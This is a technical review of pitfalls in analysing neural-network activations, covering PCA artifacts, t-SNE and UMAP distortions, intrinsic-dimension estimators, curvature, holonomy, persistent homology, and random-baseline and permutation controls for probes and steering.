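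The even–odd split is the more convincing evidence. It alternates from each number to the next, and a smooth process would give such a pattern the least variance because it is the fastest possible oscillation. The split also corresponds to the particle-pairing term in a standard formula for binding energy. The helix is less certain because Kitouni and colleagues compared their components with Shinn's pattern by eye and did not simulate a smooth process. However, they did fit a helix and change its parameters. Stretching it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, while widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions, so the network's predictions depend on the helix's shape in an orderly way.

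*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied how small transformers change during training. The models saw input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. Each model's training data used either a fixed set of rules, numbering from one to 32,768, or a new rule for each sequence of pairs. A model could succeed by memorizing its rules or by learning ridge regression, a standard method that works for any rule.

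To follow the models, Carroll and colleagues recorded each saved checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and applied PCA to the checkpoints of all the training runs together. In the plot, models with an intermediate number of rules first moved toward ridge regression and then turned away toward memorization. The researchers note in an appendix that smoothness alone could produce such a turn. They treat it as meaningful only because the models' error on new rules fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum at the same time as the turn. This happened after 9,200 training steps for the model with 64 rules and after 14,700 for the model with 128.

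Two other results support the plot. The researchers fit the PCA without the ideal solutions and projected them onto the plane afterward, and the paths bent toward the point for ridge regression. Models with very few rules went straight to memorization. But the first two components explain only 27.5% of the variance, and the curves looked fairly different when the team used evenly spaced checkpoints instead of ones concentrated early in training, so the exact shape of a path depends partly on the choice of checkpoints.

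### Circular word paths in speech models

A claim about spoken words is harder to judge. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) studied HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabeled speech and produces an activation for every 20 milliseconds of sound. They grouped spoken words by duration and averaged the activations at each moment across all words in a group. After PCA, these averages went almost once around a circle from the start of a word to its end. The angle around the circle closely tracked the fraction of the word that had elapsed, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Nine other trained models had similar circles, and across all the models the first two principal components held 54–79% of the variance in the averages.

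Those shares are in the same range as the 61% and 76% for random walks, although the comparison is rough because words of different durations were pooled. An open walk can't fully explain the circle, because it traces a horseshoe that covers only about 65% of a full turn around its center. But a smooth path that ends near its starting point makes a full turn at constant speed. Paths averaged over thousands of words might well end near where they start, because the first and last moments of a word are both next to another word. A round path and a high R² are therefore not enough to show that the model tracks position within the word.

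The baselines gave mixed results. Untrained HuBERT also produced a circle, though a flatter one, so the shape doesn't require learning. Neither an untrained version of Whisper, another speech model, nor a simple frequency analysis of the sound produced a circle, so gradual change in the sound is evidently not enough to produce one.

The researchers then looked at individual words. They used labeled recordings to find a plane, traced the path of new recordings through it, and marked a word boundary each time the path completed a turn. The scores below account for both missed and false boundaries, and a perfect score is 100.

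| How the plane was found | Trained HuBERT | Untrained HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of averages | 49.1 | 12.8 |
| LEACE, which whitens the activations and uses labels for position in the word | 66.0 | 16.5 |

An earlier method that uses no labels scored 43.9. Smoothness can't explain the results for the trained model, because a smooth process unrelated to words would complete its turns at arbitrary moments. The results for the untrained model show that a circle in the averages can exist without a usable cycle in single words.

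Smoothness may still explain why the path is round, because Naowarat and colleagues did not run the same analysis on simulated smooth sequences or on speech cut at random places instead of at word boundaries. The evidence supports the claim that two dimensions in trained HuBERT carry a good deal of information about word timing. For the other nine models, they give only averages, and smoothness remains a possible explanation.

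### What averages hide

Researchers who study language models also often average activations. For example, they may collect hundreds of prompts for each weekday and apply PCA to the seven averages. Suppose the averages lie on a circle with a radius of 1, and single activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. With 400 prompts per day, each average has an error of only about 0.1 per direction, so the plot shows a clear ring. But the averages for neighboring days are 0.87 apart, less than half the standard deviation of single activations, so a plot of single activations would show a shapeless cloud.

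Running PCA on averages also changes what the variance explained measures. Seven averages vary along at most six dimensions, and a share of 70% means 70% of the variance between the averages, which may be a tiny part of the variation between individual activations. An average can even lie where there are no activations. If "May" has one cluster of activations as a month and another as a verb, the average of both falls in the gap between them.

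Averaging can also create waves. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) attributes oscillating components in its own data to averaging before PCA, which had turned small time offsets into sine-like patterns. Plotting single activations in the plane fitted to the averages shows how much of a ring remains without averaging.

### Islands in t-SNE and UMAP

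PCA at least keeps distances within the plane it selects. t-SNE replaces them by neighbor weights. The weight of point j as a neighbor of point i is

exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all other points,

where dᵢⱼ is their distance in the full space. The method adjusts σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors, a setting called perplexity. It then places the points in the plane so that weights computed from the plotted distances match the original ones as well as possible.

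This explains why the size of a cluster in the plot means little. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another, σᵢ is ten times as large there, and the weights come out the same. Gaps between clusters are unreliable too, because adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, suppose distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 3 between them, and each point then gets an extra coordinate that is 70.7 for that point and 0 for every other. Every squared distance grows by 10,000, so all distances now lie between 100.00 and 100.05. The points are practically equidistant, but t-SNE would draw the same two clusters as before. Activations can come close to this, because the parts unique to each one tend to be perpendicular to each other.

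*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot does not always reveal how strongly the data are clustered, and that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others. In experiments, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters, but real clusters may not meet those conditions. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show at any perplexity tried, and finds that a better value of t-SNE's objective did not mean a better picture.

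UMAP also adapts its scale to each point, after subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbor, so it has similar weaknesses. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density and false paths between groups.

Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart. If seven equidistant points are drawn in two dimensions, the largest distance in the drawing is at least twice the smallest, and with 1,000 points it is at least about 30 times the smallest. Random activations with 4,096 independent coordinates are nearly equidistant, since the distances between them vary by only about 1%. *RNA velocity unraveled* makes the same point about measurements of single cells and notes that it applies to PCA too.

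Biologists disagree about how much this matters. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) concludes that the distortions make such plots counterproductive for exploring data. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) accepts that distances are lost but shows that the plots can preserve neighborhoods and known classes. A t-SNE plot of activations can likewise suggest which activations are close neighbors, but it is poor evidence for how far apart two groups are, how compact they are or whether a gap separates them.

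### Testing a shape

The share of variance explained needs a baseline. The first two principal components of a random walk can explain 76% of its variance, so if an ordered sequence gives the same total, the components' frequencies and relative sizes are more informative. A study that applied PCA to averaged activations should also report the share of variance explained for single activations.

Held-out data test whether a direction reflects anything beyond the sample that produced it. If you fit components to one random walk and project an independent walk onto them, the horseshoe disappears. The held-out data must be whole sequences or fresh prompts, since individual points held out from a sequence would fall on the curve just because their neighbors do.

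Shuffling is easy to misuse. Shuffling the points' labels doesn't change the shape of a PCA plot, because PCA ignores the order of the points. It only tests whether the labels match the positions. If seven weekdays form a ring, shuffled labels will fall in calendar order around it once in 360 tries on average. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests resampling the data to break their correlations and comparing the variances of the components. This rules out data without any structure, but a random walk would still pass the test easily, because the resampling destroys its smoothness.

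To test whether smoothness alone could explain a shape, the researcher can measure how similarity falls with separation in the real activations, generate random sequences with the same fall-off, and put them through the same averaging, choice of layer and PCA. A real circle or turning point should stand out from hundreds of these simulations, for example by recurring at the same place in independent sequences. For a cyclic concept, the simulation must also be cyclic, so it will produce circles too. A circle in the real data would then show little beyond the fact that neighbors are similar.

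Distances in the full space can show whether a curve closes. The ends of a loop are close together in that space, while the ends of a random walk are farther apart than almost any other two points, even when they have the same height in the plot. For t-SNE and UMAP, *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* describes three ways to compare a plot with the original space: how many of each point's ten nearest neighbors the plot keeps, how well distances between points in the plot correlate with the original distances, and whether each class center keeps the same nearest class centers. A plot can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the measure has to match the claim. A report that two groups of activations are far apart should include the distance between them in the full space and the typical distance within each group.

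## Measure dimension, curvature and holes without being misled

Distances in the full space avoid the distortions of a plot, and researchers often reduce them to single numbers. The usual ones are the dimension of a set of activations, the angle by which a path through activation space turns, and the number and size of the holes the points surround. Random data also gives nonzero values for all of these. Ten thousand random vectors with 4,096 coordinates seem to have about 400 dimensions, a path through unrelated points turns by 120° on average, and a random scatter of points in a plane can contain thousands of small loops.

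### Dimension from neighbor distances

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position in it. It is one for a helix and two for the surface of a ball, although PCA needs three components for either. Most estimators rely on how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors on a line, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

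The TwoNN estimator uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. If the points are evenly spread, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds some number x is then the share of the ball's volume that lies within r₂/x of the center, which is x⁻ᵈ. It follows that log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/d, so the estimate for n points is

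d = n / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

The nearest-neighbor maximum-likelihood estimator applies the same idea to k neighbors. If Tᵢ is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbor, the estimate at that point is

d = (k − 1) / [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)],

and averaging over all points gives a single value. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that both estimators approach the true dimension as the sample grows without limit.

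Real samples fall far short of that limit in high dimension. For example, among 10,000 vectors with 4,096 independent standard normal entries each, the distances between vectors have a standard deviation of only about 1% of their mean. The nearest neighbor is almost four standard deviations closer than average, and the second-nearest is typically only about a quarter of a standard deviation farther away. The ratio r₂/r₁ is therefore about 1.0025, and TwoNN returns a dimension of roughly 1/0.0025 = 400, about a tenth of the true 4,096. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the noise lies on a lower-dimensional manifold.

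Schulte and Rügamer tested both estimators on 5,000 points drawn evenly from balls of known dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the gap widened as the true dimension grew. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, ran a broader calibration with eight estimators on 18 shapes, drawing 100 samples of each. Two of the estimators use local PCA, which fits a flat patch to each neighborhood and counts the directions with substantial variance. One of these, CA-PCA, also corrects for curvature. These are some average results for samples of 2,000 points:

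| Data | True dimension | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN | Local PCA | CA-PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sphere | 20 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| Sphere, uneven sampling | 20 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Sphere, with noise | 5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Helix | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Helix, with noise | 1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Uneven sampling lowers the dimension estimates most for the 20-dimensional sphere, and activations are rarely evenly spread. Noise raises the estimates. On the helix, it moves TwoNN's estimate from the correct dimension to that of the surrounding space, because a noisy point differs from its nearest neighbors mainly in its noise.

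A larger neighborhood reduces the effect of noise but takes in more of the shape's curvature. On a ring of radius 1 with noise of about 0.1 in every direction, neighbors closer than 0.1 look like a shapeless cloud, and neighbors farther away than about 1 no longer lie along a straight line. Only distances in between give the correct dimension, 1, and with more noise or a smaller ring there may be no such distances. Collecting more data doesn't help if the number of neighbors stays the same, because the neighborhoods shrink toward the scale of the noise. TwoNN's estimate for the noisy five-dimensional sphere rose from 7.0 with 500 points to 7.8 with 2,000.

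Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. For the 20-dimensional sphere with only 500 points and no noise, TwoNN returned 15.9. Adding noise raised the estimate to 20.8, which was nearly correct only by accident.

The ranking of the estimators changed on real data. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux applied them to 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The pictures vary in two camera angles and the lighting, so they should have three dimensions. TwoNN returned 3.5, local PCA 10 and CA-PCA 26. The survey attributes the PCA methods' failure to many small variances adding up in a space with thousands of coordinates, and activations have this property too. It recommends trying a wide range of neighborhood sizes and comparing different kinds of estimator.

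### Comparing dimensions across layers and texts

Since the absolute values are unreliable, many studies compare estimates instead. They often find that intrinsic dimension rises in a network's early layers and falls later, which some researchers interpret as a phase of abstraction. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced the early rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last token of 10,000 text passages, but proved that the true dimension cannot rise. A network layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, at least for bounded inputs, and such a map cannot turn a curve into a surface. They conclude that even relative changes in the estimates do not track changes in the true dimension.

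They attribute this to near and far neighbors moving apart by similar amounts in the early layers. If a point's two nearest neighbors move from distances of 1.0 and 1.2 to 11.0 and 11.2, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.02, and an estimate based on this point alone rises from 5.5 to 55. They also found that the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the PCA variances, which is high when variance is spread over many directions. The layer profile may therefore reflect this spread more than the dimension of a manifold.

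The proof is correct, but it concerns dimension at infinitely small distances. A ribbon that is 1 wide and 1,000 long looks one-dimensional if its points are 10 apart. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width by a factor of 1,000, it looks two-dimensional, although it was always a surface. The rise in the estimate from one to two reflects a real change at the scale of the data. Schulte and Rügamer's strict definition gives every layer of a language model a dimension of zero, because texts of finite length can produce only a countable set of activations. Researchers who compare layers presumably care about dimension at some finite scale, and should specify that scale.

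A comparison between word classes shows how much the scale can matter. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) estimated the dimension of 10,000 noun activations and 10,000 preposition activations in Qwen3-8B. It used GRIDE, a generalization of TwoNN that compares the distances to more remote neighbors, here the 64th and the 128th. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, as one might expect from their greater variety of meaning. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words from each class and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

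Counting neighbors explains the reversal. Occurrences of the same word tend to lie close together. A typical noun appeared fewer than four times in the first sample, so its 128 nearest neighbors were almost all other nouns, and the estimate described how nouns differ from one another. A preposition appeared about 230 times on average, so its neighbors could all be the same preposition in other contexts. The two estimates therefore measured different things. With N activations of n equally frequent words, each word has N/n occurrences, and the k-th neighbor must be another word once k reaches N/n. The change begins at

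n = N/k,

which is about 78 words for N = 10,000 and k = 128. Osman and colleagues confirmed this rule with sets of 1 to 10,000 nouns and neighborhoods of 16 to 512. It is less exact in the last layers, where occurrences of a word no longer cluster so tightly.

Comparisons are more convincing when the texts and the sample size stay fixed. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) applied TwoNN to neighborhoods of 128 token activations in the language model RoBERTa, before and after fine-tuning it on a collection of dialogues. The average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues from the same collection, but changed by only about 0.1 on Reddit comments and Wikipedia. Word variety cannot explain the drop, because the team embedded the same texts with both models. However, fine-tuning may have lowered the estimate by making the activations less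 evenly spread rather than by removing directions.

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate dimension for each text excerpt from its 1,000 nearest neighbors among 15,000 reference excerpts. Linguistic features, such as the shares of nouns and pronouns, predicted up to 55% of the variance in these estimates. Excerpts with many common nouns and long words tended to have lower estimated dimensions in the middle layers. All excerpts end at a period, so differences in the final word should hardly matter. The team chose large neighborhoods because small ones gave unstable estimates. Each neighborhood contains 7% of the reference set, however, and the team notes that a stable estimate isn't necessarily a local one. The estimates evidently reflect something systematic about the texts, whether or not it is the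 dimension of a manifold.

### The angle between successive steps

The activations of successive tokens at one layer form a path. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measure its curvature from the steps vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ between successive activations. The angle between two successive steps is

θₖ = arccos[ vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ].

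It is 0° if the path continues straight ahead and 180° if it turns back on itself.

A path through unrelated activations turns by 120° on average at each point. Three consecutive points form a triangle, whose inner angles add up to 180°. If the points are drawn independently from the same distribution, the three inner angles have the same average, 60°. The turn at the middle point is 180° minus the inner angle there, so it averages 120°. This holds in any number of dimensions and for any distribution. In high dimension, nearly every turn is close to 120° if the points are spread over many directions, because the triangle's three sides have about the same length.

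The angle between consecutive steps of a random walk averages 90°, because each step is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, whatever the previous step was. An angle of 70° is therefore as likely as one of 110°.

Many sequences fall between these two cases. Suppose the correlation between centered activations is ρ for adjacent tokens, ρ² for tokens two apart, and so on. In high dimension, the cosine of the angle is then close to

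−(1 − ρ)/2.

The angle is 120° when ρ = 0 and about 104° when ρ = 0.5, and it approaches 90° as ρ approaches 1. A path can therefore "straighten" by up to 30° just because neighboring activations become more alike.

This matters because straightening is usually interpreted as helping a model predict the next token by extending the path in a straight line. If all steps have the same length, repeating the last step predicts the next position better than assuming no movement only when the angle between consecutive steps is below 60°. Between 60° and 90°, the best prediction along the line of the last step is a shorter step forward, and above 90° it is a step backward.

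Hosseini and colleagues define straightening as the average angle in the first layer minus the average angle in a later one. In Gemma-2-27B, they found that straightening was greatest in layers 15 to 25 for 600 narrative passages and much weaker when they shuffled the tokens before running the model. The effect therefore depends on the order of the text and isn't a fixed property of the architecture. But a difference between layers doesn't show whether the later angle is below 90°, let alone 60°. Activations in the first layer still mostly reflect individual tokens, so the starting angle is probably not far from 120°. A moderate drop from there could occur just because later activations share more context.

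In another experiment, the model read random walks on a 6 × 6 grid in which each position was a word. With longer contexts, the model learned which words were neighbors, and the paths became straighter. Across five context lengths, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of valid next words, but five averages that rise together can easily produce such a correlation. The result also has a simpler explanation than extrapolation. Learning a map of the grid would straighten the path even though the next step remained unpredictable. Suppose the model arranged the words in activation space exactly like the grid. Away from the edges, a random walk that may turn back would go straight on a quarter of the time, reverse a quarter of the time and turn sideways half the time. The average angle would be 90°, which is 30° less than for unrelated points.

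Results for question-and-answer examples are also evidence against a general link between straightness and prediction. In these examples, straightening appeared only where the prompt repeated a fixed template, and it didn't track the model's ability to solve the task. Reporting the angles along with the similarity of neighboring activations would make such results easier to interpret. Shuffling the activations after the model produces them should give angles of 120°, which is a useful check on the code.

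### Holonomy

Holonomy is the rotation of a set of axes after someone carries it around a closed loop without turning it along the way. For example, suppose an arrow at the North Pole points toward Greenwich. If someone carries it south to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole, it ends up pointing 90° away from its original direction. For a small loop, the rotation is approximately the enclosed area times the surface's curvature, so it is zero on a flat surface.

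Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, measured this quantity in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to test the hypothesis that holonomy is greater in planes spanned by meaningful directions. For each measurement, Richards took the activation at the last token of a 64-token passage and a plane spanned by two directions, then drew a circle in the plane with a radius of 0.6% of the activation's length. At points around the circle, the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, gives the change in the next layer's output for a small step in either direction. Matching these changes from each point to the next carries a pair of axes around the circle. The result was the size of the axes' final rotation divided by the enclosed area, with the area measured in the next layer's output.

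If the next layer were a linear map, the Jacobian would be the same everywhere and the rotation would be zero. Holonomy in this sense measures how the next layer bends space around a point. It doesn't describe the shape that ordinary activations form, and a different output layer could give a different value. The size of a rotation can't be negative, so numerical errors can only raise a true value of zero, and the measurement needs a baseline for comparison.

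Richards compared three kinds of planes. Active planes used two SAE directions that were active at the starting point, mixed planes used one active and one inactive direction, and random planes used no SAE directions. Richards matched the planes on a size measure at two levels, so the 390 starting points gave 2,340 measurements. Richards preregistered the hypothesis, the analysis and the rules for a verdict before inspecting the measurements.

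Contrary to the prediction, active planes had about a quarter less holonomy than mixed ones (difference in logarithms −0.294, 95% interval −0.440 to −0.149). The planned ranking of all three types was impossible because they did not overlap enough in size.

In a check on eight loops, the rotation grew almost exactly with the square of the radius, as it should if it is proportional to area, which supports the measurement itself. The cause of the difference is unknown. Active planes used the pair of features with the strongest joint activation, so they differed from mixed planes in more than meaning. Richards also lists the geometry of the SAE's dictionary and the distance from ordinary activations as possible causes. Without the preregistration, someone could have presented the same numbers as confirmation that meaningful directions are flatter.

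### Persistent homology

Persistent homology looks for holes without fixing a scale in advance. For example, suppose 12 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. We connect every pair whose distance is at most ε, and fill in the triangle between any three points that are all connected to one another. At ε = 0, there are 12 separate components. At ε = 0.52, the distance between neighbors, the points join into a ring and a loop appears. As ε grows, triangles fill in along the edge, but the middle stays open until ε = 1.73, when triangles with corners a third of the circle apart cover the center and the loop disappears.

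A barcode records each feature as a bar from its birth to its death. The barcode here has 12 bars for components, one of which never ends, and one bar for the loop, from 0.52 to 1.73. Researchers usually treat a long bar as evidence of a real hole and a short one as noise. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction, the Vietoris–Rips filtration, with one barcode for components and another for loops.

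High dimension can hide a real loop. Suppose we give each of the 12 points an extra component of length 3, perpendicular to the circle and to the other points' extra components. This adds 18 to the squared distance between any two points. The loop is now born at 4.27 and dies at 4.58, so its death scale is only 7% above its birth scale, when before it was more than three times as large. A ring that is obvious in averaged activations may therefore produce no long bar in individual ones.

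Uneven density causes the opposite mistake. Points in sparse areas connect at a larger ε than points in dense ones. A thinly sampled patch inside a dense cloud can therefore look like a hole over some range of ε, because the points around it join up before any connection crosses it. Also, if one group of activations has more points than another in the same region, its components merge at a smaller ε and it has more bars, even if both groups have the same shape.

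Loftus (2026), in *How much of persistent homology is topology?*, measured how large this effect can be. The study concerns the Ising model from physics, a grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbors. Above a critical temperature, the overall majority disappears. Physicists had computed barcodes from the positions of the majority sites, and had interpreted a sudden change at the critical temperature as topological. But the number of majority sites also changes there. Loftus therefore compared each grid with a shuffled version that had the same number of sites in random positions, and defined the topological share of a statistic S as

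(S for the real grid − S for the shuffled grid) / (S for the real grid − S for a random grid with half the sites).

For components, the topological share was at most 7%, and the shuffled grids showed the transition at the same temperature as the real ones, within the resolution of the study. Loops were more informative, with a topological share of 35% for their number and 19% for their total length on a 128 × 128 grid. A 64 × 64 grid had 2,721 loops, and its shuffled version had 2,244. The longest bar was the most informative, with a length of 48.5 in the largest real grids and 5.5 in the shuffled ones.

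These percentages apply to points on a flat grid and won't carry over to activations, but activations need the control for the same reason. Anyone who compares barcodes between layers, models or training stages should use the same number of points in each and test whether a cloud with similar density but no hole gives the same statistics.

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both, and computed barcodes from the last-token activations of 750 prompts at successive checkpoints. They measured the speed of change as the distance between the loop barcodes of neighboring checkpoints. Most of the change came early in training. As a control, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recomputed the share of change in the first third. The real share was above the shuffled average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and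 training goal.

This rules out the possibility that a few unusual checkpoints would give the same result in any order. It doesn't show that the change involves holes, since any process that slows down over time would pass the same test. Simple measures, such as movement of the average activation and the mean distance between points, also detected the early burst. They soon returned to baseline, while the loop measure stayed elevated. Malhotra and colleagues take this as a sign of continuing reorganization, but a distance between barcodes is never negative, so small random shifts in the activations would also keep it above zero.

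To test for differences between training goals, the team permuted whole training runs, because repeated samples from one set of activations overlap and treating them as independent would make almost any difference look significant. Exchanging the labels changes nothing when each goal has only one run, so the team trained three of the models three times for each goal, giving nine runs per model. Nine runs can be split into three groups of three in 280 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. The goals were indistinguishable during the early burst (p = 0.92), and differences emerged mainly toward the end of training.

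The study also compared the barcodes with those of the same number of random Gaussian points, in the same dimension and spread equally in all directions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so they would differ from these points even if they had no holes. Random points with the same covariance as the activations would be a stricter comparison.

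## Compare the finding with random and untrained baselines

Random points that spread equally in all directions differ from activations in more than their holes. A good baseline, or null model, keeps everything about the data except the structure being claimed. These are the common kinds:

| Baseline | What it keeps | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same network with untrained weights | Architecture and input text | The pattern needs no training |
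| Trained token embeddings, random later layers | Also the learned token vectors | The pattern is already in the token vectors |
| Shuffled labels | All activations, and the number of examples per label | The method can fit any labels |
| Uniformly random directions | Dimension and length | Any direction would do |
| Random directions with matched covariance and length | Also how much activations vary in each direction | The direction matters only because activations vary a lot along it |
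| Random subspaces of equal dimension | Number of dimensions | Any subspace of this size would do |

### Random directions and subspaces

Uniformly random directions are a weak baseline when activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 coordinates have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. Along a uniformly random direction, the activations have a variance of about 2. To match the activations' covariance, we draw a random vector whose coordinates have these same variances and rescale it to length one. About half of its squared length lies in the ten high-variance coordinates, so the variance of the activations along it is about 50. A direction computed by subtracting one average activation from another is also likely to lie largely in the high-variance coordinates, and it could beat uniformly random directions for that reason alone.

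In steering experiments, the random baseline also has to change the activations by the same amount as the directions being tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three SAE directions together in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. In 7 of 72 completions, the model filled its answer with placeholder text. Random directions that changed the activations' length and angle by the same amount did this in 6 of 2,400 completions, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage. However, the random directions were drawn uniformly, so the activations' variance along the SAE directions might still explain it. The random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third.

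Erasing a random plane can be an unfair baseline for erasing a plane of principal components, because the random plane usually contains much less of the variance. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, a random plane contains on average 2/4,096, or about 0.05%, of the variance. If the plane of the first two principal components contains 20%, erasing it removes about 400 times as much, so we would expect more damage even if the plane had no special role. Random planes that contain a similar share of the variance are a fairer comparison.

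A baseline also has to go through the same search as the finding. For almost any 12 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, some linear map places them exactly at the 12 hours of a clock. A researcher who used month labels to find a plane in which the months form a circle should therefore repeat the search with shuffled labels and test both planes on prompts left out of the search.

### How often chance does as well

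A permutation test repeats the analysis on B shuffled or otherwise randomized versions of the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula

p = (1 + number of randomized results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe predicts held-out labels with 68% accuracy, and 3 of 99 probes trained on shuffled labels do at least as well. Then p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, where the added 1s count the real labeling. If the labels didn't matter, the real result would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it would be in the top four 4% of the time. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.01 for 99.

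The shuffle has to preserve the labels' correlations with properties other than the one being tested. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses probes to test whether a small model's token vectors reveal WordNet categories. Words in a category may also be unusually rare or long. An ordinary shuffle would remove the labels' link to rarity and length as well as to meaning, so a probe that detected only rarity could beat it. It therefore shuffles labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and vector norm. It uses 20 shuffles, so a result has to beat all of them to reach p ≤ 0.05.

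Searching many candidates requires another adjustment. Among 32,000 SAE directions unrelated to a concept, about 1,600 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. To correct for this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recorded the largest difference over all directions in each of 200 permutations, then compared the largest difference in the unpermuted data with those 200 values.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately did not correct for testing many brain regions, standard analyses found some that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT language model with random weights, where several principal components of the activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

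### What a probe can memorize

A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit almost any yes-or-no labeling of up to 4,097 activations, so perfect accuracy on a small training set is not evidence that the activations encode the label. Accuracy on new sentences can also mislead, because words from the training set recur in them, and a probe for parts of speech may have memorized that "dog" is a noun.

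*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can memorize by training it on random tags. Each word gets one tag, so "dog" might have tag 7 in every sentence. Grammar can't explain these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For example, a probe that gets 97% of parts of speech and 92% of random tags right has a selectivity of 5 points. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. High accuracy therefore depends on the probe as well as on the activations.

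Low selectivity doesn't mean the activations lack the property, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorization. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that got 74% of random tags right, about 20 points below its score for parts of speech. This made it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy, so memorization increases it.

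Recent studies design their controls around the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a control probe can score well by memorizing words that appear in both the training and test sets. Memorizing n-grams (short sequences of words) doesn't help if the two sets have none in common. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so the control probes can use position too. All 50 real probes still beat their controls. The average margin was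 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

An untrained transformer's activations already contain information about the input, because the model gives each token its own vector and the residual stream carries that vector through all the layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the random copies.

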